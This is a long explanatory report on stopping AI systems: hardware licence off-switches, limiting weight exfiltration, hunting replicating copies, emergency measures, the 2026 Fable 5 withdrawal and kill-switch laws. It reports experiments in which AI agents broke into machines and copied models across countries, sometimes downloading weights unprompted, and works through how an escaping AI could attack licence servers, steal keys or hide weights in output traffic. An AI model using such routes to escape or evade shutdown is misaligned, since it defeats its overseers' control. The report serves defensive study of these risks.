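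| What happens | Machine that waits for a stop signal | Machine that needs a renewed licence |
|---|---|---|
| The link to the machine fails | It keeps running | It halts when the licence runs out |
| The people in charge can't respond | It keeps running | It halts, if renewal needs their approval |
| Someone forges a message | Lawful work may stop | Dangerous work may continue |

A licence scheme has to protect its keys much more carefully than a stop-signal scheme does, because a forged licence can keep a dangerous system running, while a forged stop signal can at worst halt a system that should be running.

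Chips will stop when their operators don't respond only if each licence renewal needs a fresh decision. If a server renews every licence automatically unless an operator tells it not to, the chips keep getting licences when the operator is asleep or the instruction never reaches the server. The scheme still depends on a stop signal, which now has to reach the server instead of the chip. Renewal could instead depend on a report from a monitor that the AI can't alter, or on a person's daily approval. People who approve the same request every morning will probably stop examining it, but requiring their approval still protects against an emergency in which nobody can respond, because the licences then expire.

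### How long a licence should last

Suppose a chip renews its licence only when the old one runs out. If the authorizer, the body that issues licences, decides to stop renewing just after it has issued a 24-hour licence, the chip can run for up to another 24 hours. If the decision comes at a random moment, the average wait until the chip stops is 12 hours. With a one-hour licence, the longest wait is an hour and the average is 30 minutes.

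But any outage of the licence server longer than an hour will halt every chip on a one-hour licence, whatever the chip is doing. A company with 10,000 such chips would lose between 20,000 and 30,000 hours of chip time in a three-hour outage. Even a ten-minute outage will halt the chips whose licences expire during it.

Chips can get through short outages by renewing their licences early. A chip that renews its 24-hour licence every 12 hours has at least 12 hours left when an outage begins, so it keeps running through any outage shorter than that. It also keeps running for at least 12 hours after a refusal, because in both cases no new licence arrives. Each extra hour of protection against outages therefore gives a dangerous system another hour to run after a refusal.

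Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore a broken connection or deliver new licences by satellite or on a storage device. That would work against thieves who want to use stolen chips for months, but it is far too slow for a system that could do serious harm within the hour. In the earlier example, serious harm came after 20 minutes, and detection and an automatic decision took 11 of them. Only a licence shorter than the remaining 9 minutes would be sure to expire in time, and almost any fault in the licence service would then stop lawful work. Licences that last for hours or days are better as a backup if the faster layers fail.

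Backup servers can reduce outages without lengthening the licence. If each of two servers is down 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down only 0.01% of the time. But each server needs access to a signing key, so adding a server gives an intruder another place to look for a key.

### Putting the licence in the chip

In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Aarne, Fist and Withers. According to Ansari, it is one of several proposals to put a co-processor on each AI chip that holds a signed digital certificate. A regulator would renew the certificate periodically, and the chip would slow down or halt if it expired. The regulator could then refuse to renew the certificates of chips smuggled into a country barred from having them. CNAS also discusses a US government idea to limit how fast chips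 can exchange data outside an approved group. That would make it harder to combine many chips to train a large model, but it wouldn't stop a model that is already running.

A RAND report, which Ansari also describes, proposes "Offline Licensing", under which a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. An hour's work would then take 100 hours, which may give operators enough time to intervene. However, someone with 100 expired chips would still have roughly the computing power of one licensed chip.

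Petrie's design puts thousands of small circuits, or security blocks, throughout the chip. Part of the chip's essential work passes through each block, and each makes its own check:

1. When the chip powers on, every block has a usage allowance of zero and refuses to do its part of the work.
2. The block generates a long random number, and the chip's owner sends it to the authorizer.
3. If the authorizer approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number.
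4. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry and, if it is valid, increases the allowance.
5. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the block stops working again.

The random number stops anyone from reusing an old licence. The secret key never goes on the chip, so an attacker can't extract it by taking the chip apart. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100 accelerator.

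The allowance is measured in operations rather than hours, so an allowance that lasts a day at full speed lasts two days at half speed. A system that knew its licence was about to lapse could slow down to keep running for longer, so a guarantee that it will stop within 24 hours would also need a clock. However, the allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. If the authorizer refuses a new licence and the site briefly cuts the power, the chip can't resume work. Few of the other layers can both stop a system and prevent its restart this simply.

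Short licences would also require the authorizer to issue a lot of them. One of Petrie's calculations assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, every block needing two licences a day. That comes to 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Hourly licences would raise the rate to nearly 280,000 a second.

### Tampering and stolen keys

Attackers with physical access to a chip may try to disrupt a circuit so that it skips its check, or alter the circuit itself. An attacker normally has to succeed only once, but Petrie argues that using thousands of blocks reverses this advantage. Even with a 99% chance of defeating each block, an attacker would have only about a 0.004% chance of defeating 1,000 in a row.

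That calculation assumes the attempts are independent, but a design flaw shared by all the blocks could let one trick defeat them all (a common-cause failure). Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block. Some would use different cryptography, and others would rely only on a long secret shared with the authorizer. Each licence for a block that relies on a shared secret reveals some of that secret, so Petrie proposes renewing these licences monthly instead of daily.

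Ansari compares this with two other designs. One puts a single guard processor in a sealed enclosure, which is easier to shield but is a single point of failure. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the chip could permanently disable itself. The other reuses the H100's existing performance counters. It would be the cheapest, but software can reach those counters, so they are a poor basis for stopping a system that may have taken over the machine's software. Ansari doubts that any design can be completely tamper-proof and proposes that inspectors at least be able to tell when someone has interfered. That alone would not guarantee a shutdown, because the chip may have been running without permission since the interference.

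Petrie designed the blocks mainly to stop people, such as those running a secret billion-dollar project to unlock 10,000 or more chips. An AI system inside a data centre would find it hard to edit a circuit, so it would be more likely to attack the licence server, the keys or the evidence the authorizer uses to make decisions. The design treats everything outside the blocks as untrusted, so a system that controlled all the other software on the chip could keep licences from arriving but couldn't make one.

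An AI that stole the signing key could forge as many licences as it liked. The matching public key is part of the circuit, so the owner can't replace it after a theft, and the affected blocks would accept forged licences for as long as the chip lasted. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage, and storing the keys in secure hardware. If someone destroyed every copy of a key, the chips that depended on it would stop permanently, so he also wants backups in several places, though each extra copy makes theft easier.

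### Who could abuse the keys

Whoever controls the keys for disabling chips remotely can halt other people's computers for reasons unrelated to safety. A government could threaten a rival's hospitals and banks as well as its AI laboratories. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote disabling, since many states would refuse to give anyone such leverage. One proposal he describes would require all, or a majority, of a group of governments to approve a shutdown.

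Requiring all key holders to sign a licence, rather than a majority, makes licences harder to forge but renewals more likely to fail. Suppose five governments each hold a key and all five must sign. A thief would have to steal five keys, but any one government could halt every chip by refusing to sign. If each government is unable to respond 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 4.9% of renewals would fail even though no government objected.

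If a licence needs only three signatures, no government can halt the chips alone, and renewals would fail for lack of a response only about 0.001% of the time. However, a thief would need just three keys, and a government with good evidence of danger could not stop the chips through the licence unless two others also refused to sign. Ansari writes that requiring either a majority or everyone's approval could reduce single-party control of the off-switch. This is true of the majority rule, but requiring everyone's approval lets any one member stop the chips by refusing to sign.

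### Chips without an off-switch

These mechanisms would work only on chips made with them. Ansari cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to fully develop the mechanisms, and that deploying them widely enough would take another four years. If work began in late 2026, the new chips would become widespread between 2032 and 2034.

Older chips would remain a problem during the changeover. Suppose a company has 100,000 accelerators and 90% of them need a licence. If each copy of a dangerous model runs on 64 chips, the other 10,000 could run 156 copies. Covering 90% of the chips would slow the company down but give no assurance that the model had stopped.

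In earlier work, Petrie proposed a firmware version that uses security hardware already on chips. It could arrive much sooner, but he warns that a skilled physical attack on a single weak point could defeat it. A company can also restrict its most dangerous models to licensed chips and keep older chips on a separate network, if it controls all the machines.

### What operators could buy in 2026

Ansari rates hardware off-switches as needing research and development, which on his scale means they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Some of the parts exist. The H100 can check that its firmware carries a valid signature and report on its own state to an outside verifier. Intel already sells a licensing scheme, Intel On Demand, that unlocks processor features, but it was designed for ordinary customers and not to withstand an AI system or a hostile government.

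For agents, vendors mostly offer control over accounts, permissions and network access. In Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, Harshil Parikh of the software security company Checkmarx says his company has been building agents with such controls "for a while now". He adds that somebody must be able to stop an agent immediately, "without a meeting". In TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*, Richard Wainwright of Okta, which sells identity and login management, says everyone wants a "big red button" for rogue agents. He hopes a British cyber security bill will cover kill switches. Both companies stand to gain from demand for such products, and neither comment is evidence that a particular switch works.

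Independent testing is starting to develop. Professional Security reports that CREST, a non-profit that accredits security firms, has introduced a standard for firms that test AI systems. Accreditation shows that the testers are competent, but the buyer still has to ask them to test the off-switch.

A useful test would give a harmless agent two logins, a scheduled task and a second process on another machine, and then have someone press the off-switch. The testers would record how long it took for all activity to stop. They would then restart the machines, restore the network and wait past the task's scheduled time to see whether any activity resumed.

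## Stopping copies outside the developer's control

Even an off-switch that works every time stops only the machines it is connected to. If the same weights are running on someone else's computers, stopping every copy requires finding those computers and getting help from their owners, who may not know what they are hosting.

### Theft, stray agents and open release

In exfiltration, a thief or the model itself copies the weights out of the developer's systems. The copy needs nothing more from the developer to run. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had AI agents install models on other machines, and each finished copy ran entirely on its new machine.

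Sometimes an agent runs on a machine outside the developer's control, but the model behind it stays with the developer, who can cut the agent off by refusing its requests. This works only while the agent depends on that model. Air and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose weights are not public. They gave these agents the files of Qwen3.5, a model that anyone can download, and told them to install it on another machine. If Anthropic or OpenAI had cut off the agent afterwards, the Qwen copy would have kept running.

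Publishing a model's weights puts copies outside the developer's control without the model having to escape, because anyone can download them and the developer can't recall them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that users can also cheaply remove a published model's trained refusals and disable any monitor attached to it. The developer can't patch weaknesses in these copies because it doesn't host them. It therefore has to decide before publication whether it will ever need to shut the model down. Barnett and colleagues see no technological hurdle to limiting open release, though a government would still need the will to do it.

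### How long the weights take to leave

Exfiltration is easier to prevent than to reverse, because the weights of a large model are a very big file that is slow to send over a limited connection. Sending one terabyte takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second, but about 93 days if the developer limits outgoing traffic to 1 megabit a second.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that people need 45 minutes to notice a problem, decide and act. By then a third of the weights file has gone over the fast connection, but only about 0.03% over the slow one. A third of the weights won't run as a model, but someone could resume the transfer later, so the developer has to track the total data that leaves over months.

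The limit protects the weights only under certain conditions:

- All traffic has to pass through the limited connection. With ten such connections, the terabyte is gone in about nine days.
- The equipment that enforces the limit has to be out of the system's reach.
- Nobody can carry the weights out by hand. A one-terabyte drive fits in a pocket.
- The system's useful output has to fit under the limit.

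The last condition is hard for a popular service to meet. If 100,000 people are receiving text at 200 bytes a second each, the service is sending 160 megabits a second. At that rate, a terabyte could leave in about 14 hours. If checks on the output kept hidden data to 1% of the traffic, it would take about 58 days. A developer can set a much tighter limit on a model that only a few researchers use.

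The protection is much weaker for smaller models. The table compares a one-terabyte model with a 27-billion-weight model, stored at two bytes per weight or compressed to half a byte per weight.

| Size of the weights | At 1 gigabit a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 93 days |
| 54 gigabytes | 7 minutes | 5 days |
| 13.5 gigabytes, after compression | Under 2 minutes | 30 hours |

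Somebody watching could still stop a transfer that takes five days, but probably not one that takes seven minutes. A limit on outgoing traffic also doesn't stop an agent from getting published weights elsewhere. In some experiments by Air and colleagues, the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face, which hosts published models, instead of copying it from the original machine, though nobody had suggested the download.

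### What a copy needs to keep running

A copy outside the developer's control needs hardware, a way to pay for or steal the use of that hardware, and ongoing maintenance. Defenders can try to deny it each of these.

A copy needs fairly powerful hardware to run. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, the model with 27 billion weights ran on one accelerator with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a model with 122 billion weights ran on two. Barnett and colleagues propose tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and concentrating AI chips in a small number of registered sites. Chips that stop working without a renewed licence would also help, once enough of them exist. Developers could also build models that run only on particular hardware, so that leaked weights would be of little use elsewhere. Barnett and colleagues give this idea their lowest readiness rating.

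A copy needs an account and money to rent hardware. Barnett and colleagues suggest that cloud companies, online financial services and freelance work platforms verify who their customers are, or at least that they are human. They also mention publicity campaigns urging people not to cooperate with rogue AI systems, since a copy could pay or persuade someone to pass the check for it. If a copy breaks into machines instead of renting them, the best defence is to find and fix those machines' weaknesses beforehand.

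A copy that has a machine to run on may not keep it for long. Owners install updates, replace equipment, change passwords and notice when an expensive accelerator is busy for no reason. The copy has to survive each of these events or move to another machine first. Defenders therefore get repeated chances to remove it, although these may be months apart on a neglected machine.

### How well models can copy themselves

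A model that can do all this without help could self-replicate. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as deploying a complete, working replica, including the weights and the software that runs them, on other machines without human supervision.

AISI has tested the component skills separately. Its tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud provider, so they cover some of the barriers Barnett and colleagues would rely on. On 11 such tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

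These tasks are simplified versions of the real ones. The best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves on a machine and keep access to it. In practice, a model would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had an independent 60% chance of completing each of four stages, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not show that a model could replicate itself in the real world, or that it would try to without being told. In late 2025, AISI considered it unlikely that a model would succeed in real conditions.

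Air and colleagues, at Palisade Research, have since tested the whole sequence. Their agents had to break into another machine, install a model there and get it to respond. The 27-billion-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, copied itself in 33% of 48 runs, and the larger Qwen3.5 model in 19% of 47. Agents based on closed models installed Qwen3.5 rather than copies of themselves, and they improved quickly from one release to the next. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of runs, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, in 81%. GPT-5 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of runs. Developers have since released stronger models.

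In a further test, the researchers gave one instruction to a copy of Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada. It installed itself on a machine in the United States, and that copy started another in Finland, which started one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no further human help. The researchers then ended the experiment, although the last copy could have continued.

These results measure ability under conditions that favoured the agents. The researchers told the agents to replicate, built each target with a single easy weakness and no defences, and gave every target a suitable accelerator. Machines like that are much rarer on the internet. The published rates also exclude runs in which the model refused. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and its success rate with those included was only 15%. Excluding refusals is still the right choice for an external guarantee, because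 a refusal depends on the model's motives.

Some developers now give the ability to replicate autonomously less weight in their rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's safety policy once listed it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version no longer does. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer affects whether a model can be released. A tripwire for this ability could still warn defenders before any copy exists.

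### Why clean-up is harder than prevention

Suppose that 100 copies are running on computers around the world and that investigators have a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance that they find all 100 is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. To have a 99% chance of finding them all, they would need a 99.99% chance of finding each one.

The searches for different copies might not be independent. If the copies all communicate in the same recognisable way, investigators who learn to spot one can probably spot most of the others. But if several copies share a good hiding place, investigators may miss all of them. Investigators also have no clear sign that they have found every copy, because a dormant copy produces no activity.

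A missed copy can also make more copies, and their number grows if each one produces, on average, more than one working successor before somebody removes it. In the third round of a series of chain experiments by Air and colleagues, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 6% of attempts. At that rate, each copy would need about 17 attempts to produce one successor, compared with three at a 33% success rate. Stronger defences on ordinary machines therefore make each attempt less likely to succeed and give defenders more time between successes.

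Suppose each copy makes another every ten days on average. Defenders have to remove more than 10% of the copies every day to reduce the total. If they remove 8% a day, 100 copies become 200 in about five weeks. At 12% a day, it takes about 230 days to go from 100 copies to one, and at 20% it takes about 46 days. If defenders are already removing copies faster than new ones appear, a modest increase in the speed of removal can therefore save months.

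People trying to stop the copies will probably start out behind. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that replication often goes unnoticed at first and then escalates quickly. It suggests that monitoring and licensing computing power would probably come too late once a replicating system is loose. People have often had to wait for replicating systems to run out of resources, as with some wildfires, or learn to live with them, as with established invasive species.

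### Emergency measures and their costs

Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, would begin an emergency response by tracing the copies. Investigators could look up the network addresses the copies use or recognise text the copies have written. In the optimistic case, the copies are in a few data centres that authorities can find and switch off. If the copies are on many personal computers, tracing them may be effectively impossible.

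Governments may also need to know who is responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants had to advise the US president after a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Correct attribution emerged as a key need in shaping the international response. An attack by an escaped system could look like one by a hostile state, and a government that retaliated against the wrong party would lose help it needed to find the copies.

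If tracing fails, the remaining measures do much more damage. Barnett and colleagues list shutting down parts of the electrical grid, electromagnetic weapons and very widespread cyberattacks as subjects for research. They don't know whether any of these could stop a system that had spread across ordinary computers.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three measures that might have global reach and that the United States might be able to take alone at short notice. It considers only the extreme case of an AI that threatens both the continuity of the US government and human well-being on a large scale.

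The first measure is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that can destroy electronics on the ground. Buildings offer some protection, and data centres may be especially well shielded, so nobody can know the effect without trying it. Vermeer estimates that covering just 10% of the world's land with a strong pulse would take about 150 detonations. The attack could wreck the power and communications that people would need to keep fighting the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake it for a first strike and retaliate with their own nuclear weapons.

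Shutting down the internet would slow the copies' spread and make it harder for them to coordinate. It would also disrupt banking, emergency services, industrial control systems and military operations. No single switch turns off the whole internet. Nine of the twelve organisations that run the root servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses are based in the United States. But computers elsewhere keep their own records, so most lookups would continue for about a day, and a capable AI could use the numerical addresses directly. Blocking the routes between networks would require control of many companies outside the United States. Vermeer thinks physically disconnecting the whole internet in time would be impossible. Even a successful shutdown would leave the existing copies running, and people would have to organise their removal without the internet.

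Vermeer's third option is to release other AI tools against the escaped system. One type would spread to the same machines and use up their computing power, while another would hunt for copies and delete them. Defenders could run a hunter on whole data centres, whereas the escaped system might have only the machines it could break into. But a hunter with enough freedom to win might itself be impossible to control. An off-switch in the first type of tool would help people remove it afterwards, but the escaped AI might find and use the switch. Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than his other two options, though still highly speculative.

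He concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable and that governments should prepare joint responses before a crisis. With an agreed plan, each country could act against the copies on its own territory instead of relying on one drastic act by the United States. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) similarly calls for better international coordination and for developers to prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Barnett and colleagues also propose adding fail-safes to stock markets, power grids and supply chains, so that harm from an AI system spreads less easily. Unlike the other emergency measures, these would be useful even if no AI ever escaped.

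### Whether a large model could hide

The largest models may have difficulty spreading copies all over the world. Holding a terabyte of weights in memory takes at least 13 accelerators with 80 gigabytes each, and these must exchange data quickly to run the model at a useful speed. Few personal computers could contribute much. Most suitable machines are in data centres that use a lot of electricity and have known owners. An escaped copy of a very large model could therefore run in few places, and authorities could search them.

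This argument is good for the largest models but weakens as smaller ones improve. A model that fits on one accelerator has already copied itself as often as GPT-5.4 managed to install a copy of Qwen3.5. AISI observes that the cost of developing a system with a given ability has fallen quickly. A model with a dangerous ability may need a large, conspicuous cluster today but only a single machine later. A guarantee that relies on a model's size should therefore state the minimum hardware that can run the model, and developers should recheck that figure as compression improves.

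Data centres are easier to find than the copies inside them, because a copy that uses a stolen cloud account looks much like a paying customer's work. If inspectors can't tell which of a data centre's thousands of jobs is the copy, they may have to stop every job.

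## Who may order a stop, and whether they will use the power

Stopping every job in a data centre would halt the work of customers who have done nothing wrong. Somebody needs the authority to order a stop, enough evidence to justify it and the will to go through with it. If any of these is missing, even a working off-switch might not be used in time.

### Four questions about any stop

Perez treats a stop as an institution as well as a piece of engineering. He asks four questions about it:

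- What can people stop, how quickly, and with what harm to others?
- Who may order the stop, under what conditions and over whose objections?
- What evidence is enough to justify it?
- Whose knowledge counts when people disagree about the evidence?

Who may order a stop, and whether they will, are much harder questions to answer for an AI agent than for an escalator. One company may have trained the model, another may run the agent and a third may own the servers, while the first person to notice the harm may control none of them.

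Voluntary cooperation can fill some of the gaps. When the Conficker computer worm began spreading in 2008, antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it. But a participant quoted by Perez said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 led to a stop that was technically easy, but almost everything else about it was disputed. The order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, and within hours Anthropic had cut off every customer.

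The government has not published its legal basis. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the Commerce Department probably relied on export regulations, which let it impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without public consultation. He finds this plausible on its face, but it is unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review also questions whether access to a model is a controlled release of technology, noting that the letter required a licence for the models themselves and did not mention particular dangerous outputs.

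The two sides also disagreed about the evidence. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable.

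Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the bypass narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known, and said the government had provided only verbal evidence. The company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that every other model Anthropic tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a strong interest in the result, but outsiders could repeat them on the public models. The government disclosed no specific finding that others could check.

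No independent body had the job of settling the argument. Amazon, which reported the bypass, was an investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power. Anthropic says that government testers examined its old and new safeguards after the order and agreed that they were extremely strong, but this review would have been more useful beforehand.

The stop also had drawbacks. It covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warns that barring such staff from a model can exclude researchers needed to fix it. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, argues that the order hurt people defending computer systems and angered Europeans.

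The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Anthropic says its new filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Perez notes that current laws on stopping AI have almost no provisions for this kind of staged return, in which each step requires evidence.

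### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses, to find out how often people stop AI systems that are causing harm. He set aside 80 incidents to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

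| What happened | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No stop: one was available but nobody used it | 340 | 28% |
| No stop: the means existed but the legal authority did not | 506 | 42% |
| No stop: the technology did not exist | 126 | 10% |
| A company or other private institution stopped the system | 76 | 6% |
| An agency or government ordered a stop | 58 | 5% |
| A court ordered a stop | 41 | 3% |
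| A platform or cloud provider cut the system off | 34 | 3% |
| An automatic technical stop worked | 32 | 3% |

In about 80% of the incidents, nothing stopped the system while the harm was happening. Perez did not count a withdrawal after the harm was complete. For example, a security robot at a shopping mall hit a small child and then resumed its patrol. Perez counted this as no stop, even though the mall took its robots out of service within days.

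The 340 incidents in which a stop was available but not used are the most direct evidence that access to a switch is not enough. When a stop was available, a person or an automated system used it about 41% of the time. The true share is probably higher, because an incident is less likely to be catalogued if a stop prevented the harm. For the same reason, the 80% figure doesn't mean that people fail to stop four out of five dangerous systems.

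The classifications are also uncertain. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only 60%. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their scores were 0.46 and 0.32. Perez resolved disagreements by rules he had fixed beforehand and decided the hard cases himself. He also checked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, chosen mainly because they were difficult or important, and changed five. Two models can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated methods.

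The finding that authority was missing more often than technology depends heavily on how Perez classified deepfakes and other AI-generated content. He treated them as a legal gap, although no technology can reliably screen such content in advance. Among systems that acted over several steps with little supervision, technology was missing more often. Of the 35 such cases in which a stop was possible but absent, 30 lacked the technology and five lacked the legal authority. A new law could therefore authorize someone to stop an agent when they have no technical means of doing so.

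These agentic systems were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for systems that were not agentic. Perez warns that his classification of autonomy is among the least reliable in the study. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system resisting an attempt to stop it, so the study provides little evidence about how institutions would cope with a system that resisted capably.

### What the law required by October 2026

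Perez also examined forty instruments for governing AI, including laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping, and only three of those apply to an AI system in operation. The other four rely on suspending a service or revoking permission to use it. None of the safety frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provides for halting a running model.

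Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that a human overseer can intervene in their operation or interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". High-risk is a legal category that includes many systems used in areas such as employment and education. The article doesn't say what evidence justifies pressing the button or when the system may resume, and no public authority has the power to press it. Under Article 26, a business using the system must suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed.

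These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Separately, Article 93 lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission can fine a provider that fails to comply up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

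In Korea, the head of any central government agency may require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, unless the recipient has good cause to refuse. Perez doubts this would work in an emergency, because the power is spread across so many agencies and no dedicated organisation supports it. Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to act after a serious incident and lets the competent agencies demand a temporary suspension. Perez considers Vietnam's division of responsibilities the most complete of any country's.

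**United States.** According to Perez, no American law written for AI lets an official halt a running system. An executive order signed in early June set up only a voluntary arrangement for early government access to models. On 29 September, the White House and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord that covers controls and audits but does not mention halting a system.

The AI Kill Switch Act would change this. Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that it covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million of computing. These companies would have to maintain the ability to stop their systems and could face penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The Secretary of Homeland Security would issue the order after consulting the Secretary of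 Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the office of Representative Ted Lieu.

The Secretary could act after a "covered incident". TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* says this includes a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. Perez criticises the bill for responding to a completed incident instead of an imminent one. Even a fast switch can prevent only later harm if it is used after the deaths.

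Hall reports that the bill was still in committee in mid-September. Congress had not enacted it by early October. In August, Lieu said that unauthorised hacks by AI models made it urgent to pass the bill that year, according to his office's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026). IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* mentions a Senate bill, announced in September, that proposes an "emergency button" to make shutdown easier.

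In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a model, its training and any derivatives they controlled. A later law, SB 53, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These can include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. The law does not give the office or anyone else authority to stop the model.

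**United Kingdom.** The government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026 (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*). The article's title refers to the objection that systems created in the United States would still overwhelm Britain. That is a good reason not to expect a national switch to stop AI everywhere, but one could still stop a dangerous system running in British data centres or connected to British hospitals.

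### Whether a government should hold the power

The main argument for letting a public authority order a stop is that a developer pays for the stop but may not have to pay for all the harm its model could cause if left running. Suppose that withdrawing a model would cost its developer $200 million, and that leaving it running carries a 1% chance of $50 billion in damage. The expected damage is $500 million, so a withdrawal that prevents it is worthwhile for society. But if bankruptcy would limit the developer's loss to $10 billion, its expected loss is $100 million, and it does better financially by keeping the model running.

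Developers also design the tests and interpret the results, so anyone with the power to overrule them would need the independent access to evidence that Perez proposes. Other industries already work this way to some extent. Perez points out that in 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded every Boeing 737 MAX on preliminary evidence after two fatal crashes; waiting for proof could have allowed a third.

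In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless sets out a similar case for the June order, in which officials stop the possible harm first and judge the technical merits afterwards. This approach makes most sense when a mistaken stop causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. Withdrawing a model that hundreds of millions of people can use is disruptive, although the government could reverse it.

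The argument against giving officials this power is that they can misuse it or set too low a bar for ordering a stop. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that every AI model will have vulnerabilities that need patching, and asks whether the government may switch off a company's models whenever one appears. Anthropic said that applying the June standard to everyone would essentially stop all the leading developers from releasing new models.

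There was also reason to suspect that the order was political. The Defense Department had already blacklisted Anthropic, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. This doesn't prove a political motive, but without a published standard the government had no good way to show that there wasn't one.

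Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, and the disagreement is largely about the rules for using that power. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders two days before the order.

Perez proposes an emergency power to order cloud companies and others who control the infrastructure to interrupt specified AI activity when serious harm is imminent. Each order would give reasons, limit disruption to other users and state the conditions for resuming. It would expire after a short time unless officials again showed that it was necessary, and those affected could seek prompt review.

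The AI Kill Switch Act has some of these protections. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, the Secretary would have five days to answer, and a federal appeals court could then review the order. The request would not suspend the order. This is sensible in an emergency, because companies would usually object if doing so delayed a stop. But the bill sets no time limit on the order and no conditions for restarting, so a mistaken stop could last as long as the review takes.

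Such rules would have addressed many of the complaints about the June order. Someone with technical knowledge and no stake in the answer would still have had to judge whether the Amazon report was serious.

### Why people may leave the switch alone

Even people with clear authority to order a stop may not use it. RAND's Michael Vermeer told Hall that the incentives are "just not aligned" with using a kill switch, even when building one is trivial, because stopping a system disrupts operations and weakens its operator's competitive position. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley added that people might have to decide before they have all the facts.

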